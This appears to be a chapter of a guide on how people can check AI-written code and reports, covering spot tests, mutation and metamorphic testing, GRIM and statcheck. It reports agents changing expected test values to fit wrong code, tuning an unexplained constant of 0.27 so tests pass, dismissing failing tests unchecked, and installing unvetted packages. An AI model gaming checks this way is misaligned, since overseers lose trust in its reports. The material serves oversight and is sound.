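Human programmers make similar mistakes. *An Empirical Study of API Misuses of Data-Centric Libraries* (Galappaththi, Nadi and Treude, 2024) collected 49 misuses of NumPy, pandas and three similar libraries from a programmers' forum and from corrections to published code. Of these, 51% involved a function's parameters. In 55%, whether the call was correct depended on the dataset.

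Of the 49 misuses, 41% crashed the program and 35% gave wrong output without an error message. If an agent ran the code and fixed every crash, silent errors would make up 59% of the remaining misuses (35/59). The true share is probably higher, because the sample includes only misuses that somebody had noticed. Reading the function's documentation would often not have helped, since it contained a relevant warning or rule in only 39% of cases.

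Galappaththi and colleagues also discuss transposing and reshaping, two functions that are easy to confuse. Suppose a table has the rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, and the next step needs three rows of two. Transposing the table turns its rows into columns and gives 1, 4 / 2, 5 / 3, 6. Reshaping it keeps the numbers in their original order and gives 1, 2 / 3, 4 / 5, 6. The program runs with either result because both have the right dimensions, but only one puts the right numbers together in each row.

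### Outdated calls

Libraries change after a model's training ends, so the model may use a function that no longer exists or now works differently. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang et al., 2026) tested 11 older models, including GPT-4o-mini, on 270 changes to popular Python libraries. The models received a short description of each change and had to write an example that used the new version. When they tried to use it, 42.6% of their examples ran. Adding the full documentation raised this to 66.4%, and prompting the models to reason and check their work raised it by about 11 percentage points.

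An agent that runs its code would notice most of these failures, but a changed default is harder to notice. In 2019, the machine-learning library scikit-learn raised the default number of decision trees in its random forest models from 10 to 100. Code that relied on the old default still ran but could give different predictions.

### Whether programmers notice surprising functions

*Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (Brun, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured how well programmers understand functions that don't behave as their names suggest. In the study, 129 Python programmers, 91 of them professionals, read short programs and answered questions about how each would behave. Some programs contained a function with a known security trap. For example, Python 2's `input` function sounds as if it only reads what the user types, but it also runs the text as code.

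The programmers answered correctly for 74% of the programs without a trap and 36% of those with one. The gap was widest for the simplest programs, perhaps because people read them less carefully. The programmers didn't find the programs with traps any harder and were just as confident in their answers. Experienced programmers did no better than beginners.

*Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots* (Ivory, Towse and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 37 freelancers. A trap reduced the odds of a correct answer by 72%, compared with 83% in the original study, and experience again made no detectable difference. The freelancers did unusually well on a separate reasoning test, so some of them may have used AI to answer the questions.

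These traps concerned security, so the figures may not apply to statistical defaults. But in both cases a reader needs to know what the function does beyond what its name suggests. Few of Anderson's spreadsheet users knew this about VLOOKUP. The programmers in Brun's study were answering questions about a few lines of code, and some may have guessed correctly, so someone who skims a whole program would probably do worse than 36%.

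If 10% of programs contain such a trap, and a reader catches 36% of those traps and wrongly flags 5% of the correct programs, about 7% of the programs the reader passes will still be wrong.

### What remains after an agent has run the code

Running the code should expose most invented functions. In a compiled language such as Java or Rust, an unknown name prevents the program from being built. Nogueira and colleagues point out that in Python the same kind of mistake appears only while the program is running. The program has to reach the faulty line, so the agent's test can miss an invented function in rarely used code.

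An agent may also replace an invented function with a real one that does something slightly different. The error message then disappears, even though the code is still wrong.

Running the code does not protect against an invented package name that somebody has registered, because the installation succeeds. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%) had become real packages within roughly six months, and at least one contained malicious software. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malicious packages in the past. An agent that installs packages without asking may run harmful code before anyone has read the name. The supervisor or the agent's software has to check beforehand that the package is in the registry and who published it, since an attacker's package would be in the registry too.

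A test also covers only the system where the agent runs it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a real Amazon package to a company's web service without checking that the package worked in that environment. The live service crashed, and the developers had to restore an earlier version.

Wrong defaults and badly matched data are more likely to remain, although software can catch some of them. Yan and colleagues' agent system checks certain operations against the data before running them. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", for instance, the system rejects a filter for "United States" because it would find nothing. Errors in transforming data, such as bad joins, affected 3.7% of its delivered results, compared with 12.4% for the older system. Errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%.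 The two systems differ in other ways, but the pattern is plausible because software can more easily test whether a column contains a value than whether the question called for that column.

A supervisor can make more of these errors visible by asking the AI to write out every option that affects the result. In both NumPy and pandas, `std(ddof=1)` divides by one less than the number of values, so the reader doesn't have to remember the default. A name such as `angle_degrees` makes a missing conversion easier to spot. A `validate` setting on each join shows what the AI assumed about the keys. The reader still has to decide whether those choices suit the task.

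## Trying the work on a few inputs

A supervisor who can't tell from the code whether the AI's choices suit the task can do a spot test, which means running the work on a few chosen inputs and looking at the outputs. For example, someone checking an AI-written function for delivery charges might enter a 2-kilogram parcel and compare the result with the price list. A wrong charge would prove that the function contains an error, but a correct one would show only that the function can price that parcel and probably others like it.

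### How much a few tests can reveal

Suppose a fault makes the function wrong for a share q of the parcels it will have to price. One randomly chosen parcel misses the fault with probability 1 − q, and n independent ones all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one test reveals the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the fault affects 5% of parcels, ten tests reveal it with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

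| Share of inputs affected (q) | 3 tests | 10 tests | 30 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% | over 99% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

The same formula gives an upper bound on how common a fault can be when all n tests pass. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which n passes in a row would have a 5% chance, so (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

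If 100 randomly chosen parcels all pass, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3%. If only ten are tested and all pass, the bound is 26% (the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of tests gives 30%), so ten right answers in a row can't rule out a fault that affects a quarter of all parcels.

Tests also find fewer faults once somebody has run similar ones. Suppose a third of wrong programs have a fault that affects 50% of inputs, a third have one that affects 5%, and a third have one that affects 1%. Ten random tests catch half of these programs. If the AI has already run ten such tests and fixed the faults they found, ten more by the supervisor catch only 22% of the programs that are still wrong, because the faults that affect the most inputs are gone.

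### When the tests resemble each other

Both formulas assume that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the work will handle. People probably prefer to test easy inputs whose right answers they already know. Suppose the function overcharges every parcel above 30 kilograms, which make up 5% of the total. A supervisor who tries 100 parcels between 1 and 10 kilograms will see 100 right answers. By the rule of three, a fault should then affect at most 3% of parcels, but this one affects 5%, and more tests of the same kind would lower the bound further.

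Tests that nearly repeat each other add little for the same reason. If ten tests amount to two different cases tried five times each, they have about a 10% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of inputs, compared with about 40% for ten different cases.

The formulas also hold only if the tester recognises every wrong output, which is easy only with a price list. Suppose the tester can estimate each correct output only to within a factor of two, and the fault doubles the result. Under the log-scale model, the tester has a 26% chance of noticing a doubled result, so ten tests reveal the fault with probability 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.26)^10, or about 12%.

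### Wrong engineering code that passed its tests

AI agents also choose tests that are too easy. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studied this in code for the finite element method, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch or vibrate. The method divides a structure into a mesh of small blocks called elements and solves equations that link them.

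The researchers wrote 17 tasks with detailed specifications. Each of six AI models attempted every task five times in each of two agent systems, where it could run and revise its code before submitting. The researchers then ran the submitted code on inputs the agents had not seen and compared its output with that of correct code. Of the 1,020 runs, 94 ended without a submission, nearly all because the agent had used up its budget. Of the 926 submissions, 249 (27%) were wrong.

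In all 249 cases, the agent had checked its work in some way. Three AI models independently classified what was wrong with the checks, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where their classifications differed.

| Weakness in the checks | Wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few situations or outputs tested | 182 (73.1%) | The agent tried only one simple shape |
| General consistency properties treated as proof | 175 (70.3%) | The agent relied on symmetry and similar properties |
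| Tests shared a mistake or unchecked assumption with the code | 71 (28.5%) | The agent used the same misreading of a material property in both |
| Agent changed the test, or reinterpreted its result, to fit the code | 30 (12.0%) | The agent replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the code after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | The change made a quantity negative that can only be zero or more |
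| Test too lenient to detect an error | 11 (4.4%) | A program that predicted no movement at all would have passed |

A submission could have several weaknesses, and 220 of the 249 (88%) had at least one of the first two. These shares describe only wrong submissions. The researchers did not classify the checks behind the correct ones, so the shares don't show how much narrow testing raises the risk of an error.

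GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to calculate how a solid structure moves over time when a force acts on it. It tested the program only on the simple shape in the table, a cube with sides of length 1 lined up with the coordinate axes. The program passed all of these tests but failed on a mesh with skewed elements.

A cube like this can hide many errors. If a program calculates a box's volume as length × length × height, a 1 × 1 × 1 cube gives the right answer, but a 2 × 3 × 5 box gives 20 instead of 30. The same can happen in finite element code, which converts between each element's own coordinates and those of the whole structure. For an aligned cube, many of the numbers in that conversion are zero, so a mistake in how the program uses them has no effect until an element is skewed.

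On the same task, GLM-5.2 checked that a central matrix in its program was symmetric, that the structure responded properly when it moved as a rigid whole, and that one conversion factor was right for the cube. Many wrong programs would pass all three checks. GLM-5.2's program also failed on the distorted mesh.

More varied inputs would probably have exposed the errors in both programs. They would not have helped Kimi K3, the model that misread the material property. Its code and its expected results were wrong in the same way, so they would have matched on any input that involved the property. Only an expected result from another source, such as a published example, could have revealed the mistake.

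### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues then had a second AI agent do the testing. The tester received the specification and a compiled copy of the program, which it could run but not read. It wrote its own tests, reran them on every new version and told the coding agent what had failed. Only the tester could submit the program.

When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, and 75 of 85 were correct when they switched roles. All of these submissions had passed the tester's checks, so 7% and 12% of them were wrong despite passing, compared with 27% for the agents that tested their own work.

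Much of that gap may come from differences between the models, since the six that worked alone did not include Astra or Fable. Without running any code, Astra had been right in 82.4% of attempts and Fable in 87.1%. The researchers did not test either model working alone with the ability to run its code, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a second agent from the benefit of running and revising the program.

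A separate tester still missed some of the errors that the coder missed. When Astra was the coder, all six wrong submissions came from two related tasks about the bending of thin plates.

### A constant of 0.27

An agent can also pass a test by adjusting its work to fit the test. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a project in which a physicist supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over 12 working days as it wrote a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The tests compared the program's output with that of CLASS-PT, an established program for the same calculation.

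The agent fixed ten of the 15 recorded problems on its own by comparing its results with the oracle's. Nguyen sped up the fixes for two more by noticing that results had the wrong magnitude, which comparisons of the curves' shapes had missed. The other three needed the physicist's judgment. In the longest episode, errors of 8% to 86% persisted through 33 of the 57 sessions while the agent kept adjusting coefficients. The tests showed that something was wrong, but the agent did not realize that the program's whole structure was unsuitable until Nguyen supplied the missing physical idea.

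After the redesign, two of the nine predicted curves still differed from CLASS-PT's by 1% to 2%. The agent multiplied one term in the formula by an adjustable constant and tried values between 0 and 1. Setting the constant to 0.27 brought the largest error across all nine curves below 1%, and the program passed every test.

The tests compared hundreds of points on the curves, but all for the same assumed universe at the same moment in its history, and the agent had chosen the constant to fit those conditions. A simpler case shows why such tests can't catch the error. Suppose the right formula is y = 2x², but a program uses y = cx, with c set to 6 so that it gives the correct answer of 18 at x = 3. The program will pass every test at x = 3, but at x = 4 it gives 24 instead of 32.

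Nguyen asked what the constant corresponded to in the theory and whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that the constant had no derivation and did not appear in CLASS-PT. Replacing it with the correct formula took three lines of code, and all nine curves then passed without any tuned constant.

The project's written rules banned "fudge factors" from the start. The agent did not classify 0.27 as one because it treated the constant as a free parameter in an existing formula. Schwartz's Claude also adjusted parameters until its curves matched a simulation, so the practice is not limited to this project.

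Elsewhere in the paper, Nguyen credits a different test with the discovery. Setting the constant to 0 pushed some of the other errors above 1%, which suggested that the constant was compensating for a flaw in the program. The constant lasted only 50 minutes. The project also had tests for other assumed universes, but they did not expose it. This evidence comes from one project, described by its own supervisor. Still, asking where each number in a formula comes from takes a minute and needs no further testing.

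### When the agent's own tests pass

Unlike the cosmology agent, which had an oracle, coding agents often have only the specification and the tests they write from it. Passing those tests is weak evidence that the code is correct. In *FeatureArc*, 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that did.

Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage of the same task, so that differences in difficulty could not affect the result. On average, 52.9% of agents whose own final tests had passed also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those whose own final tests had failed.

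The agents' tests were least informative when the code contained a mistake from the previous stage. In 713 stages, an agent's own tests passed even though its previous stage had failed. Only 24.5% of these stages passed the hidden tests. The agents rarely rechecked earlier work, and they missed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure.

Failed tests often didn't help either. The agent's last test failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these (87.5%) the agent decided that the failure was unrelated to its changes or had already existed. It could have checked by running the same test on the code from before the stage, but it did so in only 23 of the 321.

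Covering more of the specification helped somewhat. When the agent's tests touched every listed requirement, the code passed the hidden tests in 54.9% of stages, compared with 42.1% when they touched only some. A test can touch a requirement and still expect the wrong result. The researchers examined 60 stages where the code was wrong even though the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, and no earlier stage had failed. The specification stated the correct behaviour outright in 34 of these stages and implied it in another 12, while the existing code implied it in the other 14. A supervisor who knows what the software is for could have caught some of these errors by reading what each test expected.

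### Test suites written by others

Tests written by people who didn't write the code are more independent, but they also let wrong code through. In 2023, the EvalPlus project added tests to HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming problems, and some AI-written solutions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. The enlarged version, HumanEval+, no longer separates the strongest models well. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that scores on it are near the maximum and that it is likely contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems during training.

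The same weakness appeared in SWE-bench, which has agents fix reported problems in real open-source software and then tests their fixes. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies. In one, researchers read 251 fixes by an agent that used GPT-4 and found that 12.75% passed the tests but were wrong. In the other, 7.8% of the passing fixes from three systems were wrong.

Finding such gaps takes a lot of work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing possible defects in the tasks. The team set aside 73 tasks because of problems with the tests or the software that runs them, and 32 of these had insufficient tests. A supervisor with five minutes should expect to leave larger gaps.

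Even a correct fix may not be good enough to use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark whose tasks people had checked. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, and these four did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. To measure how strict they were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved 68% of those.

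METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests, after adjusting for how strict the maintainers were. Some of these changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so the rejection rate is higher than the error rate.

The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kadam reports that the leading system passed 97% of SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, so maintainers might accept more of what current models write.

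Tests of whether software works can also miss its security flaws. Kadam tested current models on SusVibes, a benchmark that checks both functionality and security, and found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

### Extreme and irregular inputs

A supervisor can find more errors with a few tests by choosing inputs where errors are likely. Suppose the price list has a surcharge for parcels of 30 kilograms or more, but the code applies it only above 30. The fault affects only parcels that weigh exactly 30 kilograms. If these are 0.5% of the total, a supervisor would need about 600 random tests for a 95% chance of finding the fault, but only one test at exactly 30 kilograms. When a rule changes at some value, that value and one on each side of it are worth testing.

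Unusual inputs can also reveal omissions that are hard to see in the code. Two thirds of the reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues never noticed that the program accepted negative amounts, but anyone who typed −1 would have found out. For an AI-written sales report, useful inputs might include:

- an empty file, and a file with a single sale;
- a refund, a missing price and a sale of zero;
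- a customer who appears twice in the address table;
- a sale on 29 February, and one just before midnight on the last day of a month.

The supervisor should decide what ought to happen in each case before running it. Otherwise it is easy to accept whatever comes out.

The numbers in a test should differ enough to show what the program did with them. If four sales are worth $1, $10, $100 and $1,000, the total should be $1,111. A result of $1,011 means the program lost the $100 sale, and $1,211 means it counted that sale twice. If all four sales were worth $100, a program that lost one sale and counted another twice would still give the right total.

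Tests with extreme inputs give little information about how often the work will fail in use. The rule of three does not apply to them because they are not a random sample. A program that passes ten well-chosen tests may be more reliable than one that passes ten random ones, but there is no simple formula for calculating how much more.

### Known relations between outputs

Even when nobody knows the right output for any interesting input, a supervisor may know how the output should change when the input does. For example, doubling every price should double the total, and shuffling the rows of a table should not change an average. Sales calculated separately for January and February should add up to the sales calculated for both months together. Software testers call such checks metamorphic tests.

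One of the simplest relations is that changing an input should change any result that depends on it. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet had a formula that was supposed to include Belgium in an average of growth rates but left it out. Changing Belgium's growth rate would have left the average the same, which would have revealed the omission without anyone having to know the right average.

A relation of this kind exposed an error in the finite element study that a comparison with a known answer had missed. Fable's first version of one program matched an exact mathematical solution to within about 10⁻¹¹ in a simple case where the deformation was the same throughout the material. Astra, the tester, then tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After a correction, four still failed.

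Astra then shifted the whole boundary of the object by the same distance. Every point inside should have moved by that distance too, but one did not. Fable traced the problem to a wrong derivative and corrected it. The final version passed all 27 tests that Astra had built up and the researchers' tests.

A relation can reveal only the errors that break it. If a labour cost calculation leaves out one of two workers, the result is half what it should be, but it still doubles when the wage doubles. The finite element agents that relied on symmetry had the same problem. A supervisor therefore has to consider which mistakes are plausible in the task and choose relations that those mistakes would break.

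The two versions of the standard deviation are a good example. Adding 10 to every number leaves both unchanged, and doubling every number doubles both, so neither test distinguishes them. The supervisor can distinguish them by writing the list out twice and running the program again. For the eight numbers in the earlier example, NumPy's default gives 2.00 for both the original list and the repeated list, while the pandas default gives 2.14 for the original and 2.07 for the repeated list. This test shows which version the program uses, but the supervisor still has to decide which version the task needs.

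### Breaking the code on purpose

These tests are useless if they would pass no matter what the program did. To check for this, a supervisor can deliberately break a copy of the program and see whether the tests fail. Programmers call this mutation testing. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, Barnes (2026) prefers the name "falsification test" and considers it especially important when one AI agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges the results.

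A typical change to the program turns "less than" into "greater than" or removes a line. Each change is meant to introduce an error, so the share of altered copies that the tests reject is a catch rate. Suppose an agent makes 20 altered copies and its tests reject 12, but two of the other eight changes have no effect on what the program does. Those two don't count as errors, so the catch rate is 12 out of 18, or 67%. The six errors the tests missed also show which parts of the program need better tests.

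Free tools such as mutmut and cosmic-ray make the changes automatically. Barnes cites research in which AI models were better than these tools at planting errors that resemble real bugs. The tests must run again for every change, which can be slow for a large program. But for a short analysis, a supervisor can ask the AI to plant ten errors in a copy and report which ones the tests caught.

A model's skill at programming is a poor guide to whether its tests can be trusted. Hamdi and colleagues used planted errors to measure how well 15 models write tests. A test succeeded only if it accepted correct code and rejected every faulty version prepared for it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 82.6%. Fable, the best at writing code, scored only 49.9%, and none of its tests succeeded on the three tasks that involved calculating how a plate bends. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct code in only 54.1% of attempts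 but came third at writing tests, with 74.3%.

The researchers had correct code, so they could require that it pass each test. A supervisor usually has only the AI's version, which may be wrong, and mutation testing then measures only whether the tests detect changes to it. Kimi K3's tests for the misread material property might have scored very well, because most altered copies of the program would have failed them, including one with the mistake corrected.

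## Checking reported numbers and references

Many people who ask an AI system for an analysis never look at the program, only at a report with averages, percentages, test results and references. Even without the data, a reader can check whether the numbers are consistent with each other and whether the references exist. Researchers have applied such checks to thousands of published papers, so there are good figures on what the checks find.

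### Impossible averages

Suppose 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a report gives their average answer as 5.19. The sum of their answers must also be a whole number. A sum of 145 gives an average of 5.18 after rounding, and a sum of 146 gives 5.21, so the reported average is impossible.

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced the granularity-related inconsistency of means (GRIM) check with this example. The check is to multiply the average by the number of people, round to the nearest whole number, and divide by the number of people again. Here 5.19 × 28 is 145.32, which rounds to 145, and 145/28 is 5.18, so the reported average of 5.19 is impossible.

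With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur. If an error makes the last two digits effectively random, the test has a 72% chance of catching it. For N people and an average reported to D decimal places, as long as N is below 10^D,

catch rate = 1 − N / 10^D

For averages reported to two decimals, the check catches 90% of errors with 10 people, 50% with 50 people and none with 100 or more. Checking several averages can still reveal a problem in a fairly large sample. Brown and Heathers calculate that if a report on 75 people contains six mistyped averages, the chance that all six will pass is only 17.8%.

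The test also works on percentages of people, because the number of people behind each percentage must be whole. Percentages reported to one decimal place are precise enough to test samples of up to 1,000. For example, 29.1% of 847 customers is impossible, since 246 customers are 29.0% and 247 are 29.2%.

Percentages without decimals are much harder to check. The rigged-calculator study *When calculators lie* misprinted two percentages as 52% and 38%. Both pass the GRIM test, because 50 of 96 students would be 52% and 36 of 94 would be 38%. Readers can spot the errors only because the paper also printed the counts. A supervisor can therefore make an AI-written report easier to check by asking for the count behind every percentage.

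### How often published averages fail

Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. They could usefully test numbers in only 71 of them, mainly because the others had large samples or no suitable whole-number data. Thirty-six of the 71 (51%) had at least one number that appeared impossible, and 16 had substantial problems.

They then requested the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems. They received data or a detailed explanation for nine, and found real reporting errors in all nine. Often the reported sample size was wrong because some participants had skipped a question or been excluded. In one article, an Excel formula selected the wrong cells and counted one group's average and standard deviation as two more people in the other group. This mechanical error was much like those in the spreadsheet audits, but the test detected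 it without the spreadsheet.

A result of nine out of nine does not show that the test never raises false alarms. Brown and Heathers had chosen the worst cases, and authors with something to hide may have been less willing to share data. In one of the nine, some of the apparent errors arose because Brown and Heathers had misread how the authors calculated a score.

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes several ways the test can raise a false alarm. Age may look like a whole number when the researchers calculated it in decimals from dates of birth. A printed average of 3.4 may be 3.40 without its last zero, or it may have been rounded to one decimal. Whole-number data from 16 people can't average 3.40, but they can average 3.375, which rounds to 3.4.

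A score may also combine several questions. If each of the 28 people had answered three questions and the report averaged all 84 answers, 5.19 would be possible, because 436/84 is 5.19. A critic of two researchers' work on smell and sexual arousal treated each score as a single whole-number rating, but the researchers had averaged two or three ratings, so some of the supposedly impossible results were possible.

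### Recomputing p-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In common statistical tests, a reader can recalculate the p-value from two other numbers in the report: the test statistic, which measures how far the data depart from "no effect", and the degrees of freedom, which depend largely on the sample size.

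A free program called statcheck checks reported p-values automatically. It converts an article to plain text, looks for results written in American Psychological Association (APA) format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. For example, if an article reports "F(1,23) = 4.5, p = .23", statcheck flags the result because the correct p-value is 0.045. It also marks the inconsistency as gross, because the correction makes a nonsignificant result significant.

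Statcheck allows for rounding. For example, it accepts a report of "p < .05" for a t statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom. A statistic of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055, but the unrounded statistic could have been as high as 2.05, which would give 0.0498.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on 30,717 articles, and it could read test results in 16,695 of them. Of these, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency. Of the individual results, 9.7% were inconsistent, including 1.4% that were grossly inconsistent.

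As in spreadsheets, a low error rate per number can still leave errors in many reports. The typical article had 11 results that the program could read. If errors were independent, 1 − (1 − 0.097)^11, or 67%, of such articles would contain at least one error. The actual share is lower, which suggests that errors cluster in certain articles. Finding one inconsistency is therefore a good reason to check the other numbers in the same report.

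Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Nuijten and colleagues suggest that researchers may not double-check results that agree with their expectations. Deliberate rounding and journals' preference for significant results could also explain the difference.

### The dispute over statcheck

Critics say that statcheck misses too much. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short pieces of text and found that small departures from the APA format often made it skip a result. For example, it skipped results when a semicolon replaced a comma, or when an effect size, a common and useful addition, appeared between the test statistic and the p-value. The program also mistook many unfamiliar statistics for chi-square statistics and so calculated the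 wrong p-value. Böschen cites an estimate by Schmidt that the program catches only 52% of errors.

The program's developers reply in *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) that statcheck catches 85.3% to 100% of errors and correctly passes 96.0% to 100% of consistent results, depending on the settings. Schmidt and the developers are probably measuring different things. In a comparison with 49 articles that people had checked by hand, statcheck could read only 67.5% of the results, so a clean report is reassuring only about the results it could read. If it catches 85% to 100% of the errors in those results and none in the rest, and errors are equally common in both, its overall catch rate is about 58% to 68%, which is not far from Schmidt's figure.

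False alarms arise mainly when researchers correct for having run several tests. Someone who runs three tests may multiply each p-value by three, so that 0.02 becomes 0.06. Statcheck recalculates 0.02 and flags the corrected value as an error, but it doesn't flag results that needed the correction and didn't get it. In the 49 articles, statcheck flagged 56 of 775 results. Eleven of these flags came from such corrections, and another 11 from results printed as "p = .000". Statcheck counts these as errors because a p-value can't be exactly zero, but the people who checked by hand had accepted them. The developers later found that corrections were more common than they had thought, though not common enough to explain the high share of articles with errors.

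### What consistent numbers can hide

Both tests find errors in copying, counting and rounding. They usually miss logic errors, because a wrong method applied consistently gives numbers that agree with each other. If an AI-written program duplicates some customers in a join, it calculates the average, the test statistic and the p-value from the same faulty table. The reported sample size will also match if the program counts the duplicated rows.

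An AI agent's program can write its results directly into a report, which prevents most copying errors and leaves less for these tests to find. The tests are more useful when a language model retypes, summarises or makes up the numbers. A made-up two-decimal average for 28 people has about a 72% chance of failing the GRIM test. But if the model makes up 28 answers and then averages them, the average will always pass.

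### What peer reviewers find

Checking the method itself takes a reader who knows the subject. Journals normally have such readers, called peer reviewers, judge a paper before publication from the manuscript alone. Researchers have measured how many errors reviewers catch by deliberately adding errors to manuscripts.

In an experiment published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the medical journal BMJ inserted eight errors into a paper that was about to be published and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two errors, or 25%. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected the number of errors found.

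Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, repeated the measurement on a larger scale. They randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a training workshop, a self-taught course or no training, and sent each of them three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

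Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, meaning that patients were not assigned to treatment truly at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Even so, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found it, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection. A favourable review was therefore weak evidence that the paper was free of even this basic flaw.

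Training reviewers helped only a little. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, estimates that trained reviewers found 0.55 more errors per paper, a gain of about 6 percentage points if a paper contains nine errors. Cochrane has low confidence in this estimate because it comes from a single trial. According to a summary of the BMJ research by ASAPbio, a group that works to improve scientific publishing, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, and trained reviewers were more likely to recommend rejection. Part of the gain may therefore have been a greater readiness to criticise.

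*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the BMJ trial spent nearly two hours on a paper, so these low catch rates were not the result of haste. The experiments may understate what reviewers noticed, since someone who has found a fatal flaw may not list the others. But it would be optimistic to expect a supervisor who skims an AI-written report for five minutes to catch more than 30% of the errors in its method.

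A specific checklist can help much more than general training, at least with omissions. Early-career researchers who used one to look for missing information in reports of clinical trials caught 84% of the gaps and wrongly flagged 37% of the adequate items. Ordinary peer reviewers caught 19% and wrongly flagged 20%, so the lack of a comment on an item was no evidence that the report had covered it properly. The checklist probably helped because it listed what the reports should contain. According to Cochrane, just reminding reviewers by email to use a checklist has little or no effect.

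### Rerunning the code

If the report comes with its data and code, the reader can rerun the program with little effort. Doing so can answer three separate questions: whether the code runs, whether it produces the reported number, and whether that number is right.

Much published research code fails when someone else tries to run it. Trisovic and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, ran over 9,000 files written in the statistics language R, which researchers had shared alongside their papers, and 74% stopped with an error. After an automatic clean-up fixed some common problems, such as missing libraries and references to folders on the author's own computer, 56% still failed. Most of these errors show only that the code doesn't run on another machine, so the published results may still be correct.

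In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) measured the second step as well. A Jupyter notebook combines code with its saved output, so a program can compare a new run's output with the original. The researchers installed the required software for 10,388 notebooks and ran them.

| Outcome | Notebooks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped with an error | 9,185 | 88.4% |
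| Ran, but gave different results | 324 | 3.1% |
| Ran and gave identical results | 879 | 8.5% |

Of the 1,203 notebooks that ran to the end, 27% gave different results. Some differences may be harmless, for example if the code uses random numbers. A reader who checked only that the notebooks ran would have missed them all.

A reported number can be wrong even if rerunning the analysis reproduces it. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would have given the same wrong average every time someone opened it. Rerunning can reveal that somebody changed a number by hand, copied it from an older version or left a step out of the shared code, but it can't reveal a logic error that the program repeats on every run.

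An AI agent's code should run successfully more often than these researchers' code did, since the agent has usually just run it. To make the check more informative, the supervisor can ask for a single command that starts from the original data in an empty folder and recreates every number in the report. A rerun that starts from saved intermediate results would skip the steps that produced them.

### Human and AI teams looking for errors

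The Institute for Replication, a network that reproduces published social science, tested whether AI helps people do more than rerun the code. Brodeur and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce the results of published papers and looked for errors. Some teams worked without AI, others used it as an assistant, and the AI-led teams gave it only minimal guidance.

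The human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced the published numbers about equally well, but the AI-led teams' success rate was 57 percentage points lower than that of the human-only teams. The human-only teams found 0.7 more major errors per team than the AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than the AI-led teams.

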